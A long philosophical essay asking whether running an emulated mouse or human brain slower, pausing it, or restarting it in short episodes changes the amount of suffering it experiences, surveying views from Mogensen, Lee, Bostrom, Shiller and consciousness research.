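The other reason to think Simone's lives are equal is that every run performs the same computation. Computer scientists define a computation by its sequence of states, and the standard model, the Turing machine, includes nothing about how long the machine stays in each state. If a mind is such a computation, the argument goes, the time it takes can't matter.

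Mogensen thinks we should not infer that time is irrelevant to experience from a computational model that leaves time out. Critics of the computational theory of mind have long complained that it omits time even though thinking happens in real time. The theory's defenders reply that they can add assumptions about how long the brain takes to perform each operation. Both sides therefore treat the timeless model as incomplete, and experience takes time just as thinking does.

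In a comment on Mogensen's working paper, St. Jules tried to defend the argument without relying on any theory of computation. He imagined two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one at twice the speed of the other. Signals travel twice as fast in the faster brain, and its neurons wait half as long between firings. He thought that, on any plausible theory, both brains would have the same amount of pleasure and pain.

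Mogensen replied that the same objection applies to any model that lists states in order and omits how long they last. He added that he had shown only that one argument was bad, and that the two brains might still have equally valuable experiences. When St. Jules asked what such a model fails to explain, Mogensen answered that experience unfolds in time, but he agreed that one could doubt whether this matters ethically.

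That concession leaves the two sides roughly even. A model can omit something real that has no bearing on how bad a pain is, just as a list of a computer's states omits its colour. Mogensen has shown that the computational model can't establish that clock time is irrelevant, but he would need a separate argument to show that it is relevant, and he doesn't claim to have one.

### A pain with no amount

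The philosopher Geoffrey Lee had already used the same pairing of moments in *Subjective Duration* (2013), and reached a more unsettling conclusion. He first asks readers to choose between two hour-long pains of equal intensity. During one, the sufferer's brain runs at double speed, so the hour is like two ordinary hours. Lee expects most people to choose the other pain, and to think that subjective duration is what they care about. He then argues that experience contains nothing that could serve as a measure of subjective duration.

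Lee thinks consciousness is a series of brief experiences, each of which presents a short stretch of time all at once, as when someone hears one note follow another. The feeling of duration belongs to each brief experience, and a longer stretch of consciousness has no felt length of its own. Each moment t of a steady five-minute pain can be paired with the moment 3t of a steady 15-minute pain, and the sufferer feels the same at both. If clock time makes no difference to how a pain feels, the two pains don't differ in themselves as experiences. The sufferer can have an impression afterwards of how long the pain lasted, and Lee thinks this is as close as a long experience comes to having a felt duration.

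An agonising hour would be no less terrible if a doctor promised to make the patient remember it as short. So the patient's later impression of how long the pain lasted can't measure how much pain there was. Lee warns that his view may leave any ethics that adds up pleasures and pains with no definite amounts to add.

Few people will give up the belief that 15 minutes of pain are worse than five for a theory of how experience is put together. Mogensen treats that kind of belief as fixed, and gives up the principle that matching experiences are equally bad. Lee's argument is still a problem for both sides, because it suggests that how each moment feels can't determine how much pain there is. To get an amount, one has to multiply by something else, which could be the number of simulated seconds or of clock seconds.

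### How much of the mouse is there per hour?

*The subject in subjective time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, tries to justify multiplying by simulated time. It begins with a game from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which a player lives through a whole human life during a few minutes in an arcade. You could take off the headset and learn that your own life so far was such a game. The author can't accept that all its suffering and joy would then count as only a few minutes' worth. But a player who spent the same few minutes in the machine and came out with false memories of a lifetime would *not* have had a lifetime's worth of either. Both players end with the same memories, so the difference must lie in what happened during the game.

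The essay accepts that subjective time is the speed of thought, and suggests that Mogensen rejects this view because he has the wrong thoughts in mind. A person's mind merely races when the thoughts she is having speed up, but the world seems to go into slow motion when the processes with which she perceives and follows it speed up. The essay suggests that those processes are in some sense the person, and that speeding them up fits more of her into each second. The usual total is ∫E(t)dt, where E(t) is how good or bad an experience is at clock time t. The essay replaces this with ∫E(t)T′(t)dt, where T(t) is the amount of the subject's mental life that has gone by at time t, and T′(t) is the rate at which it proceeds.

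For an emulation, the natural choice for T′ is the run speed, s, which is 0.01 in the slowed test. That test lasts 60,000 seconds by the clock. If the mouse's distress has a constant badness of 1, the usual total is 60,000, while the essay's total is 0.01 × 60,000 = 600, the same as at full speed.

When the author put the idea to Mogensen, Mogensen asked why we should identify ourselves with our thoughts and not with our feelings. Pleasure and pain are feelings, and a thinking machine that felt nothing would have no welfare of this kind. The author takes the objection seriously and relies instead on an argument about measurement. Slowing a brain down doesn't change how many times each neuron fires during a given experience. Since we count firings and not the time each one takes, the author sees no reason to measure feelings by how long they take.

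The comparison helps less than it seems to, because other physical quantities do grow with clock time. When a film is shown at a hundredth of its normal speed, the audience sees the same frames, but the projector's lamp gives out a hundred times as much light. The essay offers a coherent way to count pain like the frames, so that slowing a run adds none, but it doesn't show that it would be a mistake to count pain as growing with clock time, like the light. It also lists several problems it leaves open, including mental states that stay exactly the same for different lengths of time.

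### What a paused emulation adds

Bostrom argues more directly for subjective time in *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, although the paper is about desires, not pains. He assumes that satisfying people's desires is good even if they never find out, and asks whether a desire counts for more the longer someone has it. In his example, Alice and Bob each live for two hours. Alice wants a certain wall to be yellow the whole time, while Bob wants it blue for the first hour and green for the second. If duration made no difference, painting the wall blue would be as good as painting it yellow, although Bob wants blue for only half his life. Bostrom divides each life into one-minute pieces and gives each piece one vote, so yellow gets 120 votes and blue and green get 60 each.

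Bostrom argues that a desire's duration has to be measured in subjective minutes because an emulation can be stopped. If clock time counted, an emulation could give any desire as much weight as it liked by having its operators switch it off for long enough. Someone who wanted to be king could sleep dreamlessly for many millennia and wake with a claim that outweighed everyone else's objections. Bostrom finds this absurd, since nothing relevant happened during the sleep. He too treats a slow emulation as a fast one with frequent pauses, so if long pauses add nothing to the weight of a desire, short ones shouldn't either.

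The argument carries over well to pain. If someone stopped the mouse in the middle of its distress and stored the saved state for a month, almost nobody would say that the mouse had suffered for a month. The short pauses in a slowed run should then add no suffering either.

A defender of clock time could agree that pauses don't count, and measure only the clock time during which the emulation is conscious. Mogensen notes that the re-runs of Simone's life might not differ in conscious clock time if consciousness has gaps. A test slowed by idle waits would then contain ten minutes of pain, and the slowing would do no harm even if clock time is the right measure. The defender could also reply that an experience might continue through a very short wait, as the picture on a screen stays lit until the next refresh, though not through a month-long one. Bostrom thinks that a halted emulation is unconscious,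 because even a person meditating on a single idea needs constant brain activity. His argument doesn't directly cover a machine that is busy throughout, as the Fudan and Fugaku machines were.

Some other preference-based views disagree with Bostrom's. St. Jules imagined two people who live nearly identical lives over the same years, with the same hopes of marrying and having children, except that one experiences time twice as fast. He thought their preferences should count about equally, whereas Bostrom's rule gives the faster person's twice the weight. A commenter on *The subject in subjective time* went further and suggested that each kind of time matters only as far as the people affected care about it. A human emulation might care a great deal about how many calendar years a slow run took, but a mouse presumably doesn't care about clock time. It wants the distress to stop, and that desire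 lasts the same ten simulated minutes at any speed.

### Choosing a speed without knowing which time counts

None of these writers works out what an operator who is unsure which view is right should do, but part of the answer follows from the two views. Slowing a complete test makes it worse if clock time is the right measure and the waits count, and leaves it equally bad if simulated time is the right measure. An operator who gives the clock-time view any credence therefore has a reason not to slow a fixed test, and the simulated-time view gives no reason to slow it.

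How strong the reason is depends on more than the credence. Suppose an operator gives the clock-time view a 10 per cent chance of being right, and suppose both views agree on how bad the test is at speed 1. The test at speed s then has an expected badness of

0.9 + 0.1/s.

At speed 0.01 this comes to 0.9 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, so the slowed test counts as nearly 11 times as bad as the full-speed one. At speed 100 it comes to about 0.9. Slowing the test carries a large risk, but speeding it up can reduce the expected harm to the mouse by at most 10 per cent, because there is only a 10 per cent chance that wall-clock length matters.

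The choice of speed 1 as the meeting point does much of the work here. One view counts simulated seconds and the other counts clock seconds, and the calculation needs an exchange rate between them. At speed 1 a simulated second and a clock second are the same length, but the views could instead agree about a test at some other speed:

| Speed at which the two views agree | Badness at speed 0.01 | Badness at speed 1 | Badness at speed 100 |
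|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 10.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 92 | 1 | 0.09 |

Each row compares the slowed test with the same test at speed 1. If the slowed test is equally bad on both views, the full-speed test is a hundredth as bad as the slowed one on the clock-time view, and a 10 per cent chance of this makes little difference. If the test is equally bad on both views at speed 100, the slower tests are so much worse on the clock-time view that it dominates the calculation despite its low credence. Slowing makes the test worse in every row, by between 11 per cent and a factor of more than ninety.

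Speed 1 is the most defensible meeting point for a mouse or a human, because every living brain runs at that speed and people's beliefs about how bad pains are come from living brains. There would be no such natural choice for a mind that never had a biological original.

The result also depends on the laboratory running a complete test. Suppose it instead has ten hours of machine time to fill with distress. On the clock-time view, there are ten hours of pain at every speed, while on the simulated-time view there is a hundredth as much at speed 0.01. With the same credences, the expected badness of the slowed run is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.109 times that of a full-speed run. Slowing therefore reduces expected badness by 89 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if the simulated-time view were certain.

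The expected badness of a slow run also depends on whether the machine sits idle between updates. Suppose the operator's 10 per cent is split evenly between a version of the clock-time view that counts idle waits and one that doesn't. The complete test at speed 0.01, slowed only by idle waits, then has an expected badness of 0.95 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95. A laboratory that needs a slow run could therefore lower its expected badness by computing each update as fast as its hardware allows and leaving the machine idle in between. A laboratory whose model is too big for its computer doesn't have that option. At the Fudan run's speed of 1/120, with the processors busy throughout, the mouse's test would count as 12.9 times as bad as at full speed.

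## Does consciousness depend on how fast the computation runs?

The calculations for the slowed mouse all assume that it is in pain at some point during its 16 hours and 40 minutes. It might instead feel nothing at that speed, or feel something even while the machine is idle. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sort 14 doubts about whether digital machines could be conscious, including one about time. The standard definition of a computation leaves out how long each step takes, so if physical time matters for consciousness, two machines could carry out the same computation even though only one of them is conscious.

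Campero and colleagues put this doubt in the mildest of their three classes. It counts against the claim that computational structure alone determines consciousness, but it doesn't rule out a conscious computer, since engineers could build one that ran with the right timing. They quote two questions from Shiller's *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* (2025). If someone paused a computation for 1,000 years in the middle of an experience, would the experience stretch over the whole interval, or would the subject feel nothing until the computation resumed? And would a computer that sat motionless for centuries between ticks of its clock have experiences that came and went?

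### What might happen between two updates

In the slowed test, the machine spends 0.1 milliseconds on each update and then waits 9.9 milliseconds. There are at least three views of what the mouse feels during the wait.

On the *transition view*, experience occurs only in the change from one state to the next, so the emulated mouse feels nothing between updates. Its pain would come in 6 million bursts of 0.1 milliseconds, which add up to ten minutes. If the operators paused the test while the mouse was in pain and restarted it a month later, the mouse would feel nothing during that month, and its pain would resume at the next update.

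On the *held-state view*, the mouse keeps experiencing the last state for as long as the machine holds it. The slowed test then contains 16 hours and 40 minutes of pain in clock time. A month-long pause in the middle of the pain adds another month of it, so operators who paused the test out of kindness would make the mouse suffer longer.

On the *minimum-rate view*, an emulation has no experience when its updates come too slowly. If the threshold lies between speed 0.01 and speed 1, slowing the test from speed 1 to speed 0.01 prevents the mouse from feeling any pain. The mouse still squeaks and pulls its paw away at the same simulated moments, and the researchers get the same data.

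The following table gives the clock time that the mouse spends in pain on each view, if the test hurts throughout:

| | Transition view | Held-state view | Minimum-rate view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test at speed 1 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Test at 0.01, slowed by idle waits | 10 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes | none |
| Test at 0.01, processors busy throughout | up to 16 hours 40 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes | none, if finished updates set the rate |
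| Added by a month's halt during the pain | nothing | a month | nothing |

The busy machine poses a problem for two of the views. It takes the full 10 milliseconds to get from one finished state to the next, so on the transition view the experience could fill all of that time. Supporters of the minimum-rate view have to specify whether the rate counts updates of the emulated brain or elementary operations, because an overloaded computer finishes few updates per second but performs as many elementary operations per second as before.

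### How seriously to take a held pain

The held-state view has some support in the way people speak of pain as a state that someone is in, since a state can last. But a single stored state of the mouse covers 0.1 milliseconds, a tenth of the length of one nerve impulse. If a pain takes even a twentieth of a second of brain activity to occur, no single state contains one, so holding a state for a month can't prolong a pain.

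A second difficulty is that if holding the right numbers is enough for pain, every stored copy of those numbers, such as a backup disk, should be in pain too. Someone could reply that only a machine ready to compute the next update counts, because the numbers on a disk do nothing until somebody loads them. That distinction is reasonable, but a halted machine also does nothing until somebody restarts it.

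Even a small chance that the view is right could matter, because halts can be so long. Suppose an operator gives the held-state view a 1 per cent chance, and a separate 10 per cent chance to the claim that the clock time of a pain matters in itself. Both have to be true for the halt to do harm, since the formula D = s × T gives a halted emulation no subjective duration whatever it feels. A 30-day halt lasts 43,200 minutes, so the expected harm is

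0.01 × 0.1 × 43,200 = 43.2 minutes of pain,

which is more than four times the length of the whole test. The remedy is cheap. If the operators can choose when to halt, they can wait for a calm moment. If they have to halt during the pain, they can copy the state to disk and clear it from the machine, which helps unless disks count as well.

### A minimum rate, measured over what stretch of time?

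The highly speculative *Causal Event Networks* (2014) states the minimum-rate view most explicitly. It postulates that consciousness needs a minimum density of computation in space and time, and that consciousness can contain only a limited number of computations in sequence. Dividing that limit by the minimum density gives the longest time over which consciousness can spread. In an invented example that ignores space, an episode that can contain at most 5,000 updates and needs at least 1,000 updates a second could last at most five seconds.

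At speed 1 the mouse gets 10,000 updates a second, and at speed 0.01 it gets 100, which would fall short of that invented minimum. But an average rate depends on the period over which it is measured. Instead of spacing the updates evenly, the operators could run 1,000 in a tenth of a second and then wait 9.9 seconds. Both schedules average 100 updates a second over ten seconds. Over a twentieth of a second in the middle of a burst, however, the bunched schedule runs at the full 10,000 updates a second, while the even one still runs at 100. If the rate over short periods is what matters, the mouse suffers during each burst on the bunched schedule but does not suffer at all on the even one.

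Anyone who holds that consciousness depends on the speed of computation must therefore specify a rate and a length of time, and no experiment has established either. A laboratory that slowed an emulation as an anaesthetic would be relying on untested values for both.

### What theories of consciousness imply

*Computational functionalism*, the view that the right computational organisation is enough for consciousness, seems to settle the matter in favour of the transition view. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, describes functionalists as identifying experiences with patterns of abstract state changes, and a halted emulation has none.

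The usual definitions of functionalism are less decisive than that. *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"*, a blog post about a later article, gives two wordings and treats them as equivalent. In one, a system is conscious if it has the right dynamics and occupies the right state. In the other, it must have the right organisation and undergo the right transitions. The two wordings are equivalent for a running brain, but they differ for the halted mouse. It occupies the right state and arguably still has the right dynamics, since it would carry on correctly if somebody resumed the run, but it undergoes no transitions. Functionalists who have never thought about pauses may not know which wording they accept.

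Campero and colleagues report an argument from the philosopher Colin Klein that favours the transitions. Anaesthetics presumably block brain activity that would otherwise have happened, rather than change what neurons that were going to stay silent might have done. This suggests that consciousness depends on what a brain is actually doing, in which case it doesn't matter what the halted mouse would do if restarted.

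Theories that describe consciousness as a process also tend to suggest that it depends on transitions between states, but they don't settle whether speed matters. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) builds on the Moment to Moment framework of Salti and colleagues, in which consciousness arises as the brain continuously updates its picture of the world and fits each new stimulus into the sequence of earlier ones. A halted emulation does no updating, but it is less clear whether an emulation that updates a hundred times slower than a brain still counts as updating continuously.

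The *Conscious Turing Machine*, a formal model of awareness, shows that a computational theory of consciousness can leave speed largely open. In the model, about 10 million unconscious processors submit pieces of information to a knockout competition, and the winner is broadcast to all of them as the content of consciousness. Each round takes one tick of a clock. With two entrants per match, there are a little over 23 rounds, since 2²³ is about 8 million. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021) uses an example tick of 100 milliseconds, which gives 2.3 seconds for the competition plus one more tick for the broadcast. It compares the total of 2.4 seconds with how long people seem to take to become aware of decisions they have made unconsciously. With ten entrants per match, the competition takes seven rounds, or 0.7 seconds.

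The length of the tick is an assumption added to make the model fit people. At speed 0.01, the same 24 ticks would take four minutes, but the competition would proceed in the same way.

*Integrated information theory* (IIT) leads to a very different answer because it ties consciousness to the physical hardware. It assigns a system a number, Φ, which measures how much more its parts determine the system's past and future states together than they do separately. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example from the theory's literature with three small devices, each made of three binary units. All three count to eight and step through the same cycle of overall states, but their units are wired differently. One of the devices splits into smaller systems and has a Φ of zero, while the other two do not.

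According to Shiller, the theory's leading proponents predict that even a perfect simulation of a human brain on an ordinary processor would not be conscious, because the physical causes and effects occur in the processor's wiring, which is nothing like a brain's. If they are right, the emulated mouse feels nothing even at speed 1, so slowing it can't make it feel less. Johnjoe McFadden, whose theory locates consciousness in the brain's electromagnetic field, makes a similar prediction about conventional computers.

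IIT might give halts some importance if the emulation ran on a chip with physical units wired like neurons. The theory counts the contribution of inactive units that could respond, so it presumably matters whether a halt leaves the units able to affect one another, as quiet neurons can, or freezes them so that no signal has any effect until the next tick.

### Brains that live in real time

Some critics hold that a mind needs real time in a way that no algorithm does. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Seth argues that an algorithm's steps could come a million years apart, whereas a brain's activity is tied to continuous physical time because living tissue decays unless it keeps working to maintain itself. He adds that experience seems to flow and does not jump from state to state.

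Seth's objection, if it succeeds, applies to an emulation on a digital computer at any speed. The program is already a sequence of separate steps at speed 1, and nothing in it decays if the next step comes late. The emulated mouse would therefore have no more experience at speed 1 than at speed 0.01, whereas the minimum-rate view says its consciousness fades as the waits between steps grow. The objection also relies on the fact that experience seems continuous. A film seems continuous too, although it is made of separate frames, so an experience that seems continuous could arise from separate steps.

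On a more modest view, digital computers can do what brains do, but they have to do it on time. Ritchie and Klein develop this idea in *Computing in the nick of time* with the 1980s video game Pac-Man. The Atari 2600 console had no memory for the picture, so the game's program had to redraw the maze as the television's electron beam crossed the screen. The beam drew a line every 63.6 microseconds. For each line, the program had to set up the left half before the beam arrived, then change the same settings just before the beam reached the middle. The processor was so slow that the dots Pac-Man eats appeared as rectangles.

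The console's picture was wrong if the program changed the settings too early or too late. Ritchie and Klein conclude that correct timing is part of the task the console computes, so an explanation of how it succeeds has to include timing. They argue that it isn't enough to add a time to the required answer and treat the computation itself as timeless, because stating when a result is due doesn't explain how a machine reliably delivers it by then.

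They also suggest that the brain is a computer with real-time deadlines of this kind. Their argument is about how to explain computers and minds, and they don't mention consciousness in it. Campero and colleagues apply it to consciousness, as a richer idea of computation that a functionalist could adopt.

The slowed mouse probably doesn't miss any deadlines. Ritchie and Klein define deadlines by the other systems a computer has to work with. If an Atari ran at a hundredth of its speed on an ordinary television, the beam would be far down the screen before the program had finished one line. Slowing the television and the player by the same factor would make the game work again. In the virtual cage, everything that depends on the mouse's brain waits for it, so the mouse meets every deadline it met at speed 1.

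The conclusion that slowing removes the mouse's pain requires a stronger claim, that the brain's deadlines are fixed in seconds of laboratory time even when nothing in the laboratory depends on when the result arrives. Ritchie and Klein give no reason to believe this claim.

### Brains of paper, sand and scattered cells

Philosophers have tested their intuitions about this question on much stranger systems. In Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain*, a young man's body is rotting away, so his scientist friends keep his brain in a nutrient bath, with a machine that can produce any pattern of firing and so any experience. They later divide the brain, until its neurons sit far apart and devices make each one fire on schedule. Every firing still happens, but it becomes very hard to believe that the man is still having his experiences. Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain"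 imagines a book that records each of Einstein's neurons, so that a patient reader could work through the pages by hand and get Einstein's answers to questions.

Shiller's version of the thought experiment happens to run extremely slowly. Each year, a publisher issues an atlas showing the state of every neuron in one brain. To prepare the next edition, the editors go through the last one page by page and work out what each neuron would do. If each edition moved the brain forward by 0.1 milliseconds, one second of its life would take 10,000 years, and the mouse's ten-minute test would take 6 million years.

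The held-state view looks especially implausible here. Between editions, the atlas sits on a library shelf with a state of pain printed in it, and few people would think it was in pain all year.

One problem with the transition view is that it seems to allow that the editors produce pain by doing arithmetic. *The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020) follows the same logic. If a closed simulation contains conscious agents, the computer that runs it can be arbitrarily slow. If speed doesn't matter, the hardware can be almost anything, including a wooden mechanism that reads and rewrites symbols in sand. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco quotes a similar case, in which someone takes a thousand years to write out the calculation behind one second of your experience. He rejects computational functionalism because he can't see how any set of simple logical operations could be conscious.

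But these are poor tests of speed, because they change several things at once. The atlas is slow, made of paper, and dependent on editors who understand what they are doing. If the editors sped up until they published 10,000 editions a second, most people who doubted that the slow atlas was conscious would probably doubt that the fast one was too. If so, their doubt isn't about speed and doesn't support the minimum-rate view.

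Campero and colleagues note the same ambiguity in Ned Block's case in which the people of China act as the neurons of one brain and signal to each other by radio. The case might show that no system engineered to compute could be conscious, or only that a brain's signals have to be properly spaced and timed. Shiller concludes from his own cases that the parts of a system need some integrity of their own to play the roles of a brain's parts. The parts of a slowed computer have as much integrity as those of a fast one.

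### Why the emulation can't tell anyone

A natural test would be to ask the emulation whether its experience changes with speed. A mouse can't answer, but a human emulation could, and its operators might hope it would report feeling less conscious when slowed or remembering a long agony after a pause.

It can do neither. The program's update rule, F, has the form

xₙ₊₁ = F(xₙ, uₙ).

Here xₙ is the emulation's state after n updates and uₙ is its sensory input at that point. In a closed simulation, the program also calculates the input from the state of the virtual body and its surroundings. The formula does not include the length of the wait between updates. Two runs that begin in the same state therefore go through the same states and produce the same words, whether the machine waits 9.9 milliseconds or a month between updates. If the program uses random numbers, the operators can supply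 the same ones to both runs.

The post *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* concludes that running slower than real time makes no difference from the simulated mind's perspective. This is right about anything the mind could notice or say, but it doesn't follow that the mind has the same experiences at every speed, which is the question in dispute.

The emulation's reports are not evidence for one view over another, because the views lead us to expect the same reports. If the minimum-rate view is true, an emulation at speed 0.01 will insist that it is in pain while feeling nothing. If the held-state view is true, an emulation halted for a month while in pain will feel pain for the whole month but remember only the few minutes it lived through before the halt. Recordings of its simulated brain activity don't help either, because they are also the same at every speed.

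An emulation connected to the real world would notice many effects of being slowed or paused. Suppose a human emulation running at speed 0.01 listens to the laboratory through a microphone. A voice with a pitch of 120 hertz would sound like a whistle at 12,000 hertz, and a three-second sentence would seem to last 30 milliseconds. If the operators paused the emulation for a month, it would see the clock on the wall jump forward. It could truthfully report the whistle and the jump. It would also miss the deadlines that Ritchie and Klein describe, because events in the laboratory don't slow down with it as events in a virtual cage do. If the emulation said that it felt confused or distressed, the whistling and the jumps might be the cause, so its report still wouldn't show how slowness affects consciousness.

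An emulation that noticed the halt still couldn't tell from that whether it had felt anything in the meantime. The clock would show that a month had passed, but on all three views the emulation would have no memories from that month. Shiller has some sympathy for the idea that consciousness is fundamentally indeterminate. If it is, there may be no fact for operators to find out about what a halted emulation feels.

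## Does running an emulation only in short episodes reduce suffering?

A laboratory that promises to run its emulated mouse "for only a minute at a time" could mean several things. Suppose a ten-minute test distresses the mouse only during the last four minutes. The laboratory might run the first minute and then stop for good, so the mouse would never reach the distressing part. Or it might run all ten minutes in consecutive one-minute pieces, pausing overnight between them. The researchers could look at the results during the pauses, but the mouse would still go through all four minutes of distress.

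The laboratory might also reload the same saved state before every episode. The amount of suffering then depends on which state it reloads and whether a repeated experience counts each time. A rule that capped every episode at one minute would permit all of these schedules, but only the schedule that simulates less of the test clearly reduces the mouse's suffering.

### Can an episode be too short to hurt?

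Suppose the operators run an emulation in episodes a tenth of a second long. If each episode continues where the last one stopped, the simulated brain can still complete a half-second process over five episodes. But if the operators reload the same saved state before each episode, the brain never gets past the first tenth of a second. If pain takes longer than that to arise, the emulation would never feel it, however many times they repeated the episode.

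The most relevant evidence on how long a conscious experience takes to form comes from human vision. In *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019) showed people a vertical line followed by pairs of lines progressively further from the centre, each for 20 milliseconds. The display looks like two streams of lines moving apart. When the lower half of the central line sits slightly to the left or right of the upper half, every line in the stream seems to have the same offset. When a later line has the opposite offset, the two offsets cancel out. Observers who knew this and tried to report only the first offset couldn't when the second came 290 milliseconds later. At 450 milliseconds, about half of them still couldn't.

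The most telling experiment had offsets at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, with the middle one in the opposite direction to the others. The first two cancelled out, but observers could report the third separately, even though it came only 160 milliseconds after the second. If the brain blended whatever was close together in time, the second and third should have merged. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues concluded that the brain collects visual information in separate windows, lasting between 290 and 450 milliseconds depending on the person. When they removed the first offset, which was in the central line, observers could report the other two separately. This suggests that the first window opens when the display appears, not when the first offset does.

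Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig (2020), in *All in Good Time*, explain such results by proposing two stages, in which the brain processes information unconsciously for a substantial period and a conscious percept then occurs at a single moment. Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026), in *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, looked for these stages in 18 people's electrical brain activity. About 200 milliseconds after an offset appeared, a classifier could detect it in activity at the back of the head, even when an opposite offset had stopped the person from seeing it separately. Activity that distinguished correct from incorrect answers appeared later, 460 to 570 milliseconds after the display began. Menétrey and colleagues warn that this later activity might reflect the decision about what to report, and that it doesn't show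 exactly when people become conscious.

If pain in a mouse worked the same way, an emulation restarted just before a shock and run for 200 milliseconds would not feel the shock. But the two-stage account has critics. In a review for the journal Inference (2022), the neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen suggests that the brain may form a new percept about every 100 milliseconds, and that later events can overwrite it for up to 500 milliseconds. The observers might have seen the first offset briefly and lost it before they could report it. VanRullen compares this to an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces, and most didn't notice when they were given the rejected photograph by sleight of hand. If he is right, an emulated mouse could feel pain during a 200-millisecond episode and have no way of reporting it.

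The psychologist Peter White, in a letter to Inference (2022), notes that 450 milliseconds was the longest value for any individual, and that the average was about 370. Other kinds of perception combine information over 80, 240 or 500 milliseconds, and one over about three seconds. White concludes that the brain runs many such processes, each on its own schedule, with no general frame of consciousness. Joost de Jong, in *Conscious vision*, also denies that effects like these show that conscious vision is slow. On the other side, Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019), in *Building perception block by block*, reply to an earlier critic that a simple sliding window can't explain why two flashes in different places look like one moving object.

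None of this gives a laboratory a safe length for an episode. The experiments also measure how long a percept takes to form after something new happens, but a state saved seven minutes into the mouse's test comes from a brain that has already been in distress for a minute. The stored voltages and chemical levels already include whatever had to build up, and the next update continues from there.

Even if the two-stage account is right about pain, very short episodes may not help. Suppose the mouse forms one percept of pain every 400 milliseconds, and the laboratory runs 600 episodes of 100 milliseconds from the same saved state. A percept forms in every episode if the state comes from the last quarter of a 400-millisecond window, and in no episode otherwise. With a state picked at random, the expected number of percepts is a quarter of 600, or 150. The episodes total 60 simulated seconds,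 and an unbroken minute of pain would also contain 60 ÷ 0.4 = 150 percepts. Restarting therefore makes the number of percepts depend on which state was saved, but doesn't lower the expected number. The choice of state might also matter little, because Mogensen notes that consciousness could hold each percept until the next one replaces it. The mouse could then be in pain throughout every episode.

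Someone could still argue that a pain is a process of a certain length, and that stored results from an earlier run can't replace the part the machine doesn't compute. On that view, resetting the mouse every five milliseconds would probably prevent any pain. But five milliseconds is only long enough for a few nerve impulses, so researchers would learn almost nothing about the mouse's behaviour. An experiment on behaviour would usually need at least several tenths of a second, which is as long as most of the windows these psychologists have proposed.

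### Suffering that takes longer to develop

Resets are more likely to prevent the kinds of suffering that take minutes or weeks to develop. In the formalin test, a standard pain test, a researcher injects an irritant into a mouse's paw. The mouse licks the paw for about five minutes and then largely stops. About 15 minutes after the injection, it starts again as inflammation and changes in the spinal cord take effect, and it may continue for half an hour or more. If operators reset an emulated mouse every minute to the moment after the injection, it would repeatedly go through the first minute of sharp pain but never reach the second phase.

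Some effects of stress take much longer than a minute to develop. A mouse's main stress hormone usually takes 15 minutes or more to peak. Researchers typically produce something like depression in rodents by exposing them to mild stresses, such as damp bedding and tilted cages, for weeks until they lose interest in sugar water. In people, the usual diagnostic criteria for major depression require symptoms lasting two weeks. An emulation that was always reset to a healthy saved state within a minute of experience could still be frightened or hurt, but it could hardly become depressed.

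This protection helps only if the emulation could develop such conditions. The Fugaku mouse cortex, with its fixed synapses and missing neuromodulators, probably couldn't, even in an unbroken run of a month. The choice of saved state also matters a great deal. If the laboratory scanned a mouse after weeks of stress, every restart would begin with the altered synapses and hormone levels. A mouse in a low mood that lasts for weeks won't recover within a minute, and the next reset would undo any recovery.

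Resets can also make matters worse by removing slow changes that help. Animals often get used to a harmless noise, but a mouse that goes back to the same saved state hears it for the first time every time. Suppose its distress starts at an intensity of 10 and halves every minute. Over t minutes, the total is

∫₀ᵗ 10 × 2⁻ᵘ du = (10 / ln 2) × (1 − 2⁻ᵗ).

Total distress is about 14.4 for one unbroken ten-minute run and about 7.2 for the first minute alone. Running that first minute ten times therefore produces about 72 if every run counts, which is five times as much as the unbroken run, although both schedules simulate ten minutes.

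### Six hundred runs of one second

The laboratory could spend its 6 million updates on one complete test of 600 seconds, or on 600 one-second episodes from the same saved state. If the last four minutes are the distressing ones, the seconds of distress come out as follows:

| Schedule | Counting every run | Counting identical experiences once |
|---|---|---|
| One complete test | 240 | 240 |
| 600 restarts from the beginning | 0 | 0 |
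| 600 restarts from seven minutes in | 600 | 1 |

Restarting from the calm beginning spares the mouse all the distress, however repeated runs are counted. Restarting from seven minutes in is two and a half times as bad as the complete test if every run counts, but almost harmless if identical experiences count only once.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues for counting every run. On this view, which he calls *Duplication*, two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences. On the opposite view, *Unification*, they have only one. He considers someone deciding whether to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so pain gives no reason against making the copy. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed somewhere else.

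He presses the point with the possibility, which he thinks likely, that the universe is infinite. Random processes would then almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. If Unification were true, nobody could ever add a pain to the universe, because every pain would already exist. (Duplication has its own trouble here, since one more pain doesn't increase a total that is already infinite. But at least it allows the torturer to have caused one.)

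Bostrom also argues that Unification would make it hard to learn from observation. In a universe where every possible observation occurs, a few observers will measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 kelvin when it is really 2.7. Our reading of 2.7 is good evidence because far more observers get the right reading than the wrong one. If identical experiences counted only once, that difference in numbers would disappear.

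His oddest example is also the most relevant to restarts. If Unification were true, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that no other brain had ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it entered a sequence of states that had already occurred somewhere, perhaps millions of years ago. Likewise, the restarted mouse would feel pain in the first episode and nothing in the other 599, although the machine did exactly the same thing each time.

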